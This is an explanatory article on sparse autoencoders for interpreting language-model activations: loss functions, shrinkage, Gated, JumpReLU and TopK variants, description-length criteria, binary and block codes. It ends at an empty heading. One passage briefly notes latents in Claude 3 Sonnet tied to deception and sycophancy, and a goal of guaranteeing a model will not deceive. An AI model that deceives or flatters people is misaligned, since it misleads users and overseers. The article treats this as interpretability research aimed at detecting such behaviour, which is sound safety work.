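# Training Sparse Autoencoders for Better Explanations of a Model's Activations

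## What a sparse autoencoder does and what explaining an activation means

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal signals of a larger one, usually a language model. As the larger network processes text, it produces long lists of numbers that people can't interpret by looking at them. An SAE rewrites each list as a sum of a few directions from a dictionary of thousands or millions. Researchers hope that each direction stands for something a person can name, such as a landmark or a type of programming error. SAEs belong to mechanistic interpretability, the part of machine learning that studies how a network computes its output. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of that field, traces the idea behind SAEs to neuroscience and signal processing in the 1990s, when researchers decomposed natural images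 into sparse sums of basis patterns and found a surprising match with cell activity in the visual cortex.

### Activations, the residual stream and superposition

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and passes a vector of numbers for each token through a stack of layers. An activation is that vector at one layer for one token. (Vision models do much the same with patches of an image.) In a transformer, the architecture of today's language models, the vector passed from layer to layer is called the residual stream. Each layer computes an update and adds it to this vector. The update comes from attention heads, which move information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the information at one token. So the activation after layer 10 is the token's initial vector, called its embedding, plus the updates from layers 1 to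 10.

Reading such a vector one coordinate at a time doesn't work. No operation in the residual stream singles out its axes. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) point out in *Toy Models of Superposition* that one could apply a random invertible linear map to a space of this kind, undo it in the weights that follow, and get a model that behaves identically but has entirely different coordinates. Inside an MLP the axes do matter, because a nonlinear function acts on each coordinate separately, but individual neurons often respond to several unrelated things.

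Superposition, the hypothesis that networks represent more features than they have dimensions, is the leading explanation for those mixed neurons. In this literature, a feature is a property of the input that the network represents as a direction in the space of activations. Elhage and colleagues demonstrated superposition by training a tiny network to store five features of unequal importance in two dimensions and recover them through a ReLU, a function that sets negative numbers to zero. When the features were dense, the network stored the two most important ones in perpendicular directions and dropped the other three. At 80% sparsity, meaning that each feature was absent four times in five, it stored four features as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90% sparsity, it stored all five, with their directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

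This is plausible at scale because, although a space of n dimensions has room for only n perpendicular directions, the number of *almost* perpendicular directions grows exponentially with n. Features stored this way interfere with one another, since one active feature looks like slight activity in many others. If only a few features are active at a time, the interference stays small, and a nonlinear function can filter most of it out. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review of the theory, gives a sense of why the filter has to be nonlinear. For a single linear map to recover every combination of non-zero features, the layer's width must grow nearly quadratically with the number of those features.

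Superposition is still a hypothesis for large language models. Barez and colleagues note that mixed neurons can arise even when a layer has enough neurons for every feature, and that dictionary methods can find interpretable directions where there is no superposition, so an interpretable dictionary does not prove superposition. There is also evidence that some features are low-dimensional surfaces rather than single directions. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, take the view that a faithful, sparse and interpretable decomposition would be a useful basis for further work whether or not the superposition hypothesis is true. That seems right, but it means the decomposition itself must be shown to have those properties.

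### The encoder, the dictionary and the standard loss

An ordinary autoencoder compresses its input into fewer numbers and rebuilds the input from them. An SAE has more internal numbers than its input has dimensions, but nearly all of them must be zero for any given input. In its primer, *Position* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2026) explains this design by noting that a whole dataset may span many concepts while a single sentence or image contains very few.

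Write x for the activation. The encoder multiplies it by a matrix E, adds a bias c and applies the ReLU. The decoder rebuilds an approximate activation x̂ from the result:

z = ReLU(Ex + c)

x̂ = Dz + b

The long vector z is the code, and each of its coordinates is a latent. The columns of D are the dictionary, with one direction per latent, so the reconstruction x̂ is a fixed offset b plus a weighted sum of the directions whose latents are not zero. The error term is x − x̂. Many papers also call latents "features", but the distinction is useful because a latent is a product of the SAE's training, while a feature is supposed to be something in the model. The encoder computes the code in one pass, which is called amortised inference, whereas classical dictionary methods solve for each input's code separately.

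Training adjusts E, D and the biases over a very large sample of activations, often billions, to minimise

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + zₘ)

The left-hand term is the squared reconstruction error. The sum on the right is the L1 penalty, with a weight λ that the researcher chooses. Researchers would like to penalise the number of non-zero latents, whose average over activations is the L0, but this count does not change when a non-zero latent changes slightly, so it supplies no gradient. The L1 penalty does supply one, but it can fall without the latents becoming sparser. Halving every latent and doubling the length of every dictionary direction halves the penalty while leaving the reconstruction and the number of active latents unchanged. Researchers usually prevent this by holding every direction at length 1. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024), Anthropic's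 study of its Claude 3 Sonnet model, instead multiplies each latent in the penalty by the length of its direction, which has the same effect.

### Shrinkage, worked by hand

Another defect of the L1 penalty is that it makes latent activations too small, as an example with one latent shows. Suppose the dictionary has one direction d of length 1, the activation is x = 2d, the biases are zero and λ = 1. The reconstruction is zd, so the correct value of z is 2, and the loss is (2 − z)² + z. The derivative of the loss is −2(2 − z) + 1, which equals zero at z = 1.5. At that value, the squared error is 0.25 and the penalty is 1.5, so the loss is 1.75. At z = 2, the reconstruction is perfect, but the loss is higher, at 2.

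This effect is called shrinkage, and it doesn't increase sparsity, since one latent is active either way. If the activation is ad for some positive number a, the loss is lowest when the latent's value is a − λ/2, or zero when a is smaller than λ/2, so the SAE underestimates strong features and misses weak ones. Lowering λ reduces this bias but lets more spurious small values through. Scaling the latents back up after training isn't always enough. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues found that an SAE trained with the L1 penalty can also learn worse encoder and decoder directions, which rescaling can't correct.

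### Setting sparsity without shrinkage

An encoder detects which latents should be active and estimates how large they are. Only detection needs a sparsity penalty. The Gated SAE, which Rajamanoharan and colleagues introduced in April 2024, therefore uses a separate path for each job. A gate outputs 1 or 0 for each latent, a magnitude path outputs a size, and the code is the product of the two. The penalty applies only to the gate. Because a gate that jumps from 0 to 1 passes back no gradient, the penalty is computed on the positive part of the gate's input. An extra loss term trains those same values to reconstruct the activation well by themselves, which increases the compute for a training step by about 50%. On models of up to 7 billion parameters, the Gated SAE needed roughly half as many active latents as the standard one for comparable reconstruction. In a small double-blind study,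 human raters found the latents of both about equally interpretable.

*Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) achieves the same separation more simply. Its JumpReLU encoder gives each latent its own threshold θ, sets values below θ to zero and leaves values above it unchanged. Suppose the encoder's raw value for a latent is high when the feature is present and low, but not always negative, when it is absent. A ReLU lets the low positive values through as false alarms. Lowering the bias would remove them but also reduce every true value by the same amount, while a threshold removes them without changing the true values.

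JumpReLU training also drops the L1 penalty and instead penalises the number of active latents directly. In the worked example, a penalty of 1 per active latent gives a loss of 4 at z = 0 and a loss of 1 at z = 2, so the minimum is at the correct value. More generally, the latent should fire at full strength whenever a² exceeds λ. The loss on any one activation is a step function of θ, with no slope to follow, but the average over many activations is smooth. Raising a threshold slightly switches off the latents whose raw values lie just above it, which lowers the penalty by λ for each of them but loses whatever they contributed to the reconstruction. Training estimates the net effect from the raw values in a narrow window around θ, using a technique called straight-through estimation. On Gemma 2 9B, an open Google model, the resulting reconstructions were better than those of Gated SAEs at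 every level of sparsity and at least as good as those of the TopK method.

Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI adapted TopK for language models in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*. TopK has no sparsity penalty. The encoder keeps the k largest latents and zeroes the rest, and the loss is the reconstruction error alone. The researcher therefore sets L0 directly, whereas other methods reach a target L0 only by trying several values of λ. The drawback is that every token gets the same number of latents, even if it carries almost no information. Large dictionaries also have dead latents, which stop firing during training and never recover. Gao and colleagues found that up to 90% of latents died when they took no precautions. They cut this to 7% in a dictionary of 16 million latents by initializing the encoder as the transpose of the decoder and adding a loss term that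 trains dead latents to reconstruct the error.

*BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024) removes TopK's requirement that every activation use the same number of latents. For a batch of n activations, BatchTopK keeps the n × k largest latent values anywhere in the batch, so activations use k latents on average, but the number can vary. On GPT-2 Small it ranged from one to more than 80, with a cluster of very low counts at the token that marks the beginning of a text. After training, BatchTopK instead applies a single threshold to all latent values, so that an activation's code doesn't depend on the other texts in the batch. This threshold is the average, over many batches, of the smallest value kept in each. BatchTopK reconstructed activations better than TopK on both models in the study, and it outperformed JumpReLU throughout on GPT-2 Small. On Gemma 2 2B, it reconstructed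 activations better than JumpReLU, but its reconstructions did less damage to the model's predictions only at the sparsest setting, k = 16.

According to Barez and colleagues, by 2026 the L1 version serves mainly as a baseline. TopK is the practical choice on a tight budget. Gemma Scope 2, one of the main open SAE collections for models above 10 billion parameters, uses JumpReLU. Barez and colleagues also warn that better reconstruction at matched sparsity does not reliably improve performance on the tasks people use SAEs for.

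### Code, label and account

"Explaining" an activation can mean three things. At the lowest level, the explanation is the code, which is a list of the active latents and their values. Templeton and colleagues trained their largest dictionary, of about 34 million latents, on activations from halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet, and fewer than 300 of those latents were active on an average token. Such a list is much simpler than the original vector, but it identifies the latents only by number and doesn't describe them in words.

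A label describes in words what a latent fires on. For example, the natural label for latent 31,164,353 in that dictionary is "descriptions of and references to the Golden Gate Bridge." The same label applies every time the latent fires, so it has to fit all of those activations. Researchers usually have a language model write the label from examples and then compute an interpretability score, which measures how well a judge can predict from the label where the latent fires.

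The most ambitious kind of explanation covers why the model gave a particular output. Suppose a model answers "San Francisco" to a question about a red suspension bridge. The explanation would identify the latents that mattered, how they depended on one another, and how they affected the answer. Finding the bridge latent active at the right token is not enough, because later layers may not use it. Errors at each level of explanation also carry into the levels above. If the code omits part of the activation and the label is too broad, an explanation that combines such labels can sound plausible but be wrong.

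### Four claims to keep apart

*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, October 2026), a critical survey of 138 studies, separates four claims: recoverability, semantic interpretability, mechanistic faithfulness and behavioural utility. An SAE study can succeed on one and fail on another. For example, a latent might predict whether a review is positive, let an engineer push the model towards positive reviews, or carry the information that the model itself uses to judge sentiment. Evidence for any one of these does not establish the others.

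Recoverability means that the dictionary finds the true underlying features. Researchers can check this directly only when they know what those features are. In one synthetic experiment that the survey reports, the data came from 128 known features, and a feature counted as found if some latent's direction aligned with it at 0.9 or better. TopK recovered 98.4% of the features with 20 active latents per input but only 23.4% with 50, so recovery depended heavily on the sparsity setting. Nobody has a list of the true features of a real language model, so the evidence that a dictionary recovers them is indirect.

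Semantic interpretability concerns whether a latent's label makes predictions that could fail. For the Golden Gate Bridge latent, Templeton and colleagues had another model, Claude 3 Opus, rate the passages on which it fired from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (a clean match). This tests whether the latent fires only on passages about the bridge, not whether it fires on all of them. Lamsiyah and colleagues rank a label that rests on selected activating examples as weak evidence, and ask for tests on unseen positive and negative cases, including near misses. For this latent, the near misses could be passages about other suspension bridges.

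An intervention can succeed even when the explanation of the mechanism is wrong. The survey's counterexample for faithfulness is a direction with two components. One tracks the concept but has no connection to the output, and the other can change the output but is normally inactive. When researchers transplant a value along the combined direction, the concept signal passes into the inactive component and changes the answer as predicted, though the model never uses that route on its own. An intervention can also miss a latent that the model does use, because redundant pathways may keep the model working normally after researchers delete it.

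Behavioural utility is the most concrete of the four, and measuring it always requires comparison with another method. CLaS-Bench scores methods for controlling which language an 8-billion-parameter Llama model replies in. A direction computed as the difference between average activations scored 84.5, while one computed the same way from SAE latents scored 42.3. The two entries used different layers, so we can't tell from the gap whether the dictionary was at fault, but anyone who only wanted to control the language would have had no reason to train an SAE. Utility also doesn't depend on faithfulness, since a latent may work well as a control even when the explanation of its role in the model is false.

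### From a one-layer model to production models

SAEs became widely used on language models in 2023. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) reported latents that were more interpretable than the units other methods found, using a small fraction of the compute needed to train the models. It also named the long-term goal of "enumerative safety", which is to list all of a model's features and use the list to guarantee that the model will not, for instance, deceive. The same year, a team at Anthropic extracted interpretable latents from a one-layer transformer. It was still unclear whether SAEs would work on the models people use in practice.

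In mid-2024, Templeton and colleagues trained dictionaries of about 1, 4 and 34 million latents on Claude 3 Sonnet. They found latents that responded to the same concept across languages and even in images, although the dictionaries were trained only on text. Some latents concerned deception, sycophancy and insecure code, and changing their values changed the model's output accordingly. The reconstructions captured at least 65% of the variance of the activations, leaving up to 35% in the error term, and roughly 65% of the latents in the largest dictionary were dead. Weeks later, Gao and colleagues published a dictionary of 16 million latents for GPT-4. When they replaced the real activations with the reconstructions, GPT-4 predicted text about as well as a model trained with 10% of its compute. This large loss suggests that the dictionary left out information that was important to the model.

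Peng and colleagues describe two large evaluations from 2025 with disappointing results for SAEs. In one, which covered 113 classification tasks, from spotting the names of basketball players to judging the mood of tweets, classifiers built on SAE latents did not beat classifiers built on the raw activations. In the other, prompting and fine-tuning both beat SAEs at steering a model towards a chosen concept. The interpretability team at Google DeepMind then gave SAE research a lower priority, and in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published in December 2025, Smith and seven co-authors announced a wider turn from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems that bear directly on safety. Peng and colleagues accept the negative results but draw a narrower conclusion, because in each failed task the researcher knew the concept beforehand. They argue that SAEs are strong when the task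 is to find out which concepts matter, such as what makes readers click on a headline, because they supply a ready-made list of candidates.

Anthropic has moved in a similar direction. Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026) reported that the company's interpretability team had shifted from fully decomposing models into components towards work likely to affect safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a competing technique, which replaces the sparse code with text by training one language model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. Anthropic's announcement of that work, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), says that SAEs and related tools have taught the company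 a great deal but "don't speak for themselves". SAEs are still being developed, and in June 2026 Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) presented a version that averages over whole turns of a conversation.

### Training on a stand-in

Most of these complaints stem from the loss, which has no term for meaning, labels or what the model does with an activation. Templeton and colleagues found that dictionaries with a low loss tended to have interpretable latents, yet they called the loss "only a proxy for what we actually care about". Gao and colleagues describe an extreme case in which an infinitely wide dictionary has one active latent per activation. It could give every possible activation its own direction, reconstruct everything perfectly with an L0 of 1, and explain nothing. Real dictionaries are finite, but better reconstruction at a given sparsity can still fail to help a reader understand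 the activations. When Bussmann and colleagues introduced BatchTopK, they did not measure interpretability directly, but expected it to hold up because the design was so close to TopK.

Training a sparse autoencoder directly on interpretability is difficult partly because of how much a judge would have to read. About 12 million latents in the largest Claude dictionary were alive, so a judge who read only twenty passages for each would have to read 240 million to grade that dictionary once, and training changes the weights at every step. Even for finished dictionaries, Gao and colleagues judged it too expensive to have GPT-4 check whether labels were precise, so they used simple word patterns as labels instead of sentences.

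The other obstacle is that an interpretability score provides no useful gradient for training. The score depends on a label written by a language model and on a judge's verdicts, and a tiny change in the dictionary usually leaves both unchanged. The same problem ruled out a direct penalty on the number of active latents. Researchers therefore train on quantities that they can compute with little compute and differentiate, at least approximately, and they inspect the labels afterwards. The first such quantity in wide use for language models was squared error with an L1 penalty. Later objectives include the number of bits needed to transmit a code (its description length), how much a reconstruction degrades the model's output, constraints on when latents may fire, and agreement with concepts that people have already named. Researchers hope that a dictionary that does well on one of these measures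 will also give a readable and true account of the model.

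## Choosing a dictionary by the length of its explanations

Researchers can't use reconstruction error and L0 alone to determine when a dictionary has become too wide. The useless dictionary that Gao and colleagues described, with a separate direction for every activation, would score best on both measures. In *Interpretability as Compression*, Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024) proposed counting bits instead. They argue that an SAE is a scheme for transmitting activations, that a good explanation of an activation is accurate and concise, and that a person must be able to understand each latent separately from the others. Among SAEs that reconstruct equally well, they therefore favor the one whose codes take the fewest bits. They call this an MDL-SAE, after the minimum description length principle, a form of Occam's razor that statisticians use to choose between models.

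### Sending activations

A sender can give a receiver a copy of a model's activations, with a small error, by transmitting the decoder once and then a code for each activation. The receiver runs the codes through the decoder. The description length is the total number of bits in the codes and the decoder. Because the sender transmits the decoder only once, the decoder's bits per token approach zero as the data grow, and Ayonrinde and colleagues leave them out.

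Leaving the dictionary's own size out of the count is harmless for an ordinary dictionary. A GPT-2 dictionary of 25,000 directions, each with 768 numbers at 7 bits per number, takes about 134 million bits, or 0.13 bits per token over a billion tokens. But if a dictionary stored each of those billion activations as its own direction, each token's code would be a 30-bit index, while the dictionary itself would take 5,376 bits per token. More data would not lower that figure, because every new token would add a direction. Researchers therefore have to count the dictionary's size or measure the error on unseen data, for which a dictionary of memorised activations has no matching entry.

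The literature is split on whether to count the length of the dictionary itself. *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (2026) treats the dictionary as shared and leaves it out of the total, while *Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) includes it. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) describes the same problem in work that decomposes a model's weights instead of its activations. One could invent a separate weight component for every input, choose it to reproduce the model's output on that input, and ignore it on all others. The fit would be perfect, but the result would be a lookup table that reveals nothing about how the model works. The paper proposes requiring that removing any combination of the components that don't matter for an input leaves the output unchanged.

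### How much error to allow

An MDL-SAE has the smallest description length of any SAE whose loss stays below a tolerance ε. The loss can be the reconstruction error or the damage to the model's predictions when the reconstruction replaces the activation. The definition doesn't specify ε, and the choice may change which SAE qualifies. In the comments on the forum version of *Interpretability as Compression*, a reader asked whether one SAE could be better at a low bit rate and another at a high one. The team replied that this seemed likely if the bit rate was fixed, but that they hadn't tested it rigorously.

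Fel and colleagues chose the tolerance ε based on what the activations are used for. They rounded the activations of DINOv3, a vision model, more and more coarsely and measured performance on three tasks. Classification and segmentation hardly suffered until the rounded activations captured only about 80% of the original variance. Depth estimation needed about 90% to keep 95% of its accuracy. So one can justify a value of ε for a given task, but probably not for a model as a whole.

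### Understanding latents one at a time

A short code can still be unreadable. A powerful nonlinear decoder might rebuild activations from fewer bits than an SAE needs, but the contribution of one latent would then depend on the values of the rest. A dictionary of 25,000 latents has about 312 million pairs, and nobody can study them all. Ayonrinde and colleagues therefore add a condition called independent additivity. If e(z) is the explanation of a code and zᵢ is the part of the code belonging to latent i, then

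e(z) ≈ e(z₁) + e(z₂) + … + e(z_D)

The plus sign means vector addition when the explanation is an activation, and something like listing the words when the explanation is a description. For example, "big", "blue", "bouncy" and "ball" together describe a big blue bouncy ball.

An SAE meets this condition for activations automatically, since its decoder adds up directions. For words, the condition is a further assumption that is sometimes false, since a fake diamond, for example, isn't a diamond. It can also fail for effects on the model. Suppose a neuron in the next layer computes ReLU(z₁ + z₂ − 1.5) from two latents that are each 0 or 1. Either latent alone gives 0 and both together give 0.5, so switching on the first changes the neuron's output only if the second is already on. Ayonrinde and colleagues say that additivity lets a researcher understand an intervention on one latent without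 understanding the others, which is true of the intervention's effect on the reconstructed activation but not, in general, of its effect on the model's later computation.

If people are to understand latents separately, the description length of a code should be the sum of the description lengths of its latents, even when coding them jointly would be shorter.

### Counting the bits

To send a code with L0 non-zero latents, the sender has to say which latents they are and what values they take. Picking out one of D latents takes log₂ D bits, because n bits can distinguish 2ⁿ options. If each value takes B bits, then

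description length ≲ L0 × (B + log₂ D)

This is an upper bound, because it ignores that the order of the latents doesn't matter and that common latents could have shorter names.

Ayonrinde and colleagues apply the bound to a public SAE for layer 8 of GPT-2, which has an L0 of 65 and 25,000 latents. With 7 bits for each active latent's value and 14.61 bits for its index, the code takes 65 × (7 + 14.61), or about 1,405 bits per token. Ignoring the order of the active latents would reduce this to about 1,100 bits. Sending the raw activation at the same precision takes 768 × 7 = 5,376 bits.

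At the other extreme, Ayonrinde and colleagues consider a dictionary with one entry for every possible sequence of 128 tokens from GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257. Only one latent is active, but identifying it takes log₂ D = 128 × 15.62, or about 1,999 bits. The paper gives the total as 13,993 bits because it mistakenly multiplies 1,999 by the 7 bits for the latent's value instead of adding them. The correct total is about 2,006 bits. The SAE's description is still the shortest, at 1,405 bits, but by a far smaller margin, and the raw activation is now the longest of the three. The comparison is rough, as they acknowledge, because the SAE captures 93% of the variance while the other two schemes lose nothing.

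The bound gives a rule for when to stop enlarging the dictionary. Doubling it to 50,000 latents adds one bit to every index, so this shortens the code only if L0 falls from 65 to 62 or lower at the same error. A researcher who looked at L0 alone would count a fall to 64 as progress, although the code would be 42 bits longer.

### Feature splitting in numbers

When researchers widen a dictionary, its latents tend to split into more specific ones, which is known as feature splitting. The forum version of the MDL argument describes a case where this is sometimes wanted, in which a latent for mathematical terminology splits into separate latents for quantifiers, category theory and so on. It also cites an unwanted case, a dictionary with dozens of latents for the letter P in different contexts.

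Ayonrinde and colleagues model the bad kind with two features, A and B, that are each either present or absent. One dictionary has a latent for each. The other has three latents that never fire together, for "A only", "B only" and "both". The reconstructions are identical. A latent that fires with probability p costs, on average, its entropy:

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

Suppose A and B each occur with probability 0.1. The table compares the two dictionaries when the features are independent, so both are present with probability 0.01, and when they usually occur together, with probability 0.09.

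| | Latents for A and B | Latents for "A only", "B only", "both" |
|---|---|---|
| L0, independent features | 0.20 | 0.19 |
| Bits, independent features | 0.938 | 0.954 |
| L0, features usually together | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| Bits, features usually together | 0.938 | 0.598 |

Splitting lowers L0 in both cases, so a sparsity penalty always favors it. But splitting saves bits only when the features occur together often enough. With these probabilities, they must occur together with a probability above about 0.025, which is two and a half times the rate expected by chance.

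The result depends largely on independent additivity, because it comes from coding each latent separately. A sender who coded A and B jointly would need 0.938 bits in the independent case and 0.595 bits in the other case with either dictionary, because both dictionaries distinguish the same four situations. This is also only a toy model. Ayonrinde and colleagues hope the criterion would limit splitting in a language model's dictionary, but they report no measurement of how much it would prevent.

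The other toy example is a hierarchy. An ordinary SAE can represent birds and other animals with two latents that never fire together. A hierarchical code instead encodes whether there is an animal and, only if there is, whether it's a bird. If animals occur with probability 0.1 and half of them are birds, the hierarchical code raises L0 from 0.10 to 0.15 and lowers the bits from 0.573 to 0.569. This saves less than 1% of the bits and requires building the tree into the encoder and decoder. The better reason to want the hierarchy is that its "animal" latent fires on every animal, whereas the general latent in the ordinary SAE doesn't fire on birds. This fault is called absorption, and nested dictionaries are designed to prevent it during training.

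### Strokes, fragments and whole digits

Ayonrinde and colleagues tried the criterion on MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits. They trained BatchTopK SAEs with various widths and values of L0 and kept those with an error of 0.0150 on test images. They then rounded the latent values as coarsely as they could without noticeably changing that error, which left about 5 bits per non-zero value, and computed the entropy of each latent from the rounded values.

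For narrow dictionaries with a high L0, most of the bits encoded the latents' values. The latents were small fragments of digits or, at the densest settings, diffuse patterns like those from principal component analysis. For wide dictionaries with a very low L0, many of the bits identified which latents were active, and the latents looked like whole digits copied from the dataset. The shortest descriptions came from dictionaries in between, whose latents were longer strokes that could appear in several different digits. The number of dead latents seemed to start rising at about the width where the description length did, though the team didn't check this systematically.

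It's an appealing result, because a stroke is roughly how a person would describe part of a digit. But the evidence that strokes are easier to interpret is how the pictures look, and the images are simple ones in which the right answer is fairly obvious. The experiment also trained each SAE to minimise reconstruction error as usual, and used description length only afterwards, to choose among them by width and sparsity. Training a set of SAEs to keep one takes a lot of compute for a large model. Ayonrinde and colleagues suggest adding the entropy to the loss as future work, using straight-through estimation or a Bayesian prior.

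### Latents without magnitudes

The values of the latents take up 455 of the 1,405 bits in the GPT-2 code. *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* (Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose, 2025) removed these values by making every latent either 0 or 1. The aim was to make latents easier to interpret, because many make sense only when they fire strongly. One latent in the study fired inside Python documentation strings over the top 70% of its range, and in many kinds of unrelated text below that. A label that fits the strong activations is little help in interpreting the weak ones, and an SAE may also encode information in the exact value.

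Their binary coder applies TopK and then replaces every positive value with 1. They mostly tested it on transcoders, which have the same structure as SAEs but predict an MLP's output from its input. On SmolLM2-135M, a small open language model, binary latents matched or beat continuous ones on the average interpretability score, but replacing the MLP with the binary coder increased the model's prediction loss more than replacing it with a continuous one.

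The average also didn't account for how often each latent fires. At layer 9, one binary latent fired on more than half of all tokens, with no pattern that the researchers could find, while no continuous latent fired on more than 10%. When they weighted the scores by firing frequency, the binary version's advantage disappeared and the continuous version scored slightly higher. They hypothesize that the information once hidden in weak activations had moved into these very frequent latents, and they write that they "cannot recommend binary sparse coders for most purposes". In the larger model they studied, SmolLM2-1.7B, the binary version scored higher on all four measures, including the two weighted ones (0.801 against 0.658 and 0.702 against 0.670), though from a single training run. The case against binary latents is therefore weaker at the larger scale than their general conclusion suggests.

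Counting bits would not have identified the frequent latents as a problem. A latent that fires on half of all tokens takes 1 bit per token to encode, or 2 bits per firing, while one that fires on one token in a thousand takes about 11 bits per firing. For a given L0, the code is therefore shorter if a few latents account for most of the firings, whether or not anyone can interpret them.

The scores can overstate how well a label describes a latent. One binary latent labeled "search" had perfect scores but did not fire on several instances of the word, some of them right beside instances where it did. The judge had seen mostly unrelated text as negative examples, so the scores were unlikely to reflect these misses.

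### Blocks of directions

By contrast, Fel and colleagues used more numbers to describe each concept. Their block-sparse featurizers group directions into blocks, keep a limited number of blocks for each activation, and let every coordinate inside an active block take any value. The idea is that a property such as a curve's orientation varies continuously, so a single direction can't capture it. InceptionV1, an older image classifier, has a family of neurons that respond to curves, each at a narrow range of angles. SAE latents divide up the angles in the same way, but a single block covered the full circle and recorded the angle as a position inside the block.

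This method compares dictionaries by adding up the bits needed to describe which blocks are active, the coordinates inside them, and the error term, plus the bits for the dictionary itself divided by the number of tokens it serves. Counting the error term makes dictionaries with different reconstructions comparable. Using blocks saves bits mainly in identifying the active parts. Choosing 16 blocks of three directions from 8,192 blocks takes about 164 bits, while choosing the same number of directions individually, 48 from 24,576, takes about 497.

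On DINOv3, the block codes were shorter than those of an SAE with the same number of units, and the best block size for the main variant was between two and four. Even when Fel and colleagues allowed blocks of 16 dimensions, the average block used only about three. Across the 288 configurations they trained, however, the bit count changed little around its minimum, and the best block size varied with the design. For the variant with an unconstrained dictionary, the best size was sometimes one, which is just an SAE. They therefore trust the direction of the effect but not any particular size. The comparison also holds the number of blocks fixed, so larger blocks bring more directions in total. These extra directions add very little to the bit count when the dictionary's bits are spread over many tokens.

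Other evidence also supports using blocks. In synthetic data built from known curved surfaces, the best-matching block recovered 93 to 97% of the variance of each surface, compared with 53% for a TopK SAE. Single blocks were also better than single SAE latents at picking out ImageNet classes. An SAE latent gives the reader one number and can sometimes be described in one phrase. Explaining a block takes a phrase for the concept and some kind of map of the space inside it, which Fel and colleagues draw by colouring image patches according to their position. Independent additivity holds between blocks but not between the coordinates within a block.

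### Whether fewer bits are easier to read

*From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (Gauderis, Dooms, Ayonrinde and colleagues, 2026) separates two quantities that the bit count combines. Representation complexity is the amount of information needed to describe the parts of a model and how they connect. Interpretation complexity is the amount needed to connect those parts to concepts a person already has. Compressing a model shortens the explanation only if it reduces representation complexity by at least as much as it increases interpretation complexity. The paper states that a concise description is not necessarily easy for a human to interpret.

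All the figures in this section so far measure the number of bits a representation takes. Gauderis and colleagues prove that compression helps interpretation if the coding scheme gives shorter codes to parts that are easier to interpret, but researchers would need to know which parts those are before designing such a scheme. Gauderis and colleagues suggest sparsity, low dimension and hierarchy as likely signs that a part is easy to interpret. This approach rests on a conjecture that humans can understand most of the important behaviour of a capable model, which may be true but can't be established by counting bits.

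Treating an explanation as a transmitted message also makes large dictionaries look better than they are for a human reader, because it leaves out the effort of learning what the latents mean. A computer can store 25,000 directions once, look them up instantly and reuse them across a billion tokens, but a person who wants to understand one paragraph has to learn the meaning of every latent that appears in it, up to 65 per token. A fairer measure for this reader would include the length of the labels, and would probably favour a smaller dictionary or one in which a few general latents provide most of the explanation.

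It's also unclear which description should be short. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* points out that SAEs give short descriptions of activations, while its own method gives short descriptions of the weights that matter on each input. People want to understand the computation, the steps that turn one activation into the next, and those steps may still be complicated even if each activation has a short description.

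In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) list brevity as one of several explanatory virtues from the philosophy of science, properties they take to be signs that an explanation is true.

| Virtue | What it asks of an explanation |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | It makes the observed data probable |
| Precision | It makes sharp predictions and rules a lot out |
| Prior | It was plausible given background knowledge |
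| Descriptiveness | It accounts for each observation taken singly |
| Co-explanation | It accounts for observations together better than singly |
| Power | Its predictions are sharp for single observations |
| Unification | Its predictions connect different observations |
| Consistency | It contains no contradiction |
| Simplicity | It has few entities, few bits or a short generating program |
| Fruitfulness | It succeeds on data that nobody had when proposing it |
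| Falsifiability | It makes predictions that tests could refute |
| Being hard to vary | Small changes to it make it worse |
| Lawfulness | It appeals to general principles |

L0 and description length both measure simplicity, L0 by counting entities and description length by counting bits, so replacing L0 with description length improves only one row of the table. Ayonrinde and Jaburi write that this change solved undesirable splitting, the choice of width, and the problem of several dictionaries explaining the same activations, but toy models and MNIST are weak evidence for that claim. They rate SAEs well on making testable predictions and working on new data, and poorly on unification and lawfulness.

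Their most serious doubt is whether the explanations are hard to vary, which they define as sitting at a local maximum of log accuracy minus complexity. Some latents improve the reconstruction but have almost no effect on the model's behaviour. They are free parameters in the explanation, because changing them wouldn't contradict anything the model does. They also add to the bit count, but a tolerance on squared error can force the dictionary to keep them. Setting the tolerance on the model's predictions instead, which the definition of an MDL-SAE allows, would remove that pressure.

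## Training the dictionary to preserve the model's outputs

An SAE trained to minimise squared error favours the directions along which activations vary most, whether or not the model uses them. Suppose activations vary along two perpendicular directions, a wide one with a standard deviation of 10 and a narrow one with a standard deviation of 1, and the dictionary has room for only one. Dropping the wide direction adds 100 to the average squared error, while dropping the narrow one adds 1, so training keeps the wide one. Now suppose the next layer multiplies the wide direction by 0.01 and the narrow one by 10. Dropping the narrow direction, as training does, would typically change that layer's result by 10, whereas dropping the wide one would change it by only 0.1.

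Real models are also much more sensitive to some directions than to others. In *Features that Make a Difference*, Olmo, Wilson and colleagues (2024) added random vectors to activations and measured the change in the model's prediction loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gives to the actual next token. The change in loss was only weakly correlated with the length of the added vector, and could vary by up to three orders of magnitude depending on the vector's direction.

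### Massive activations

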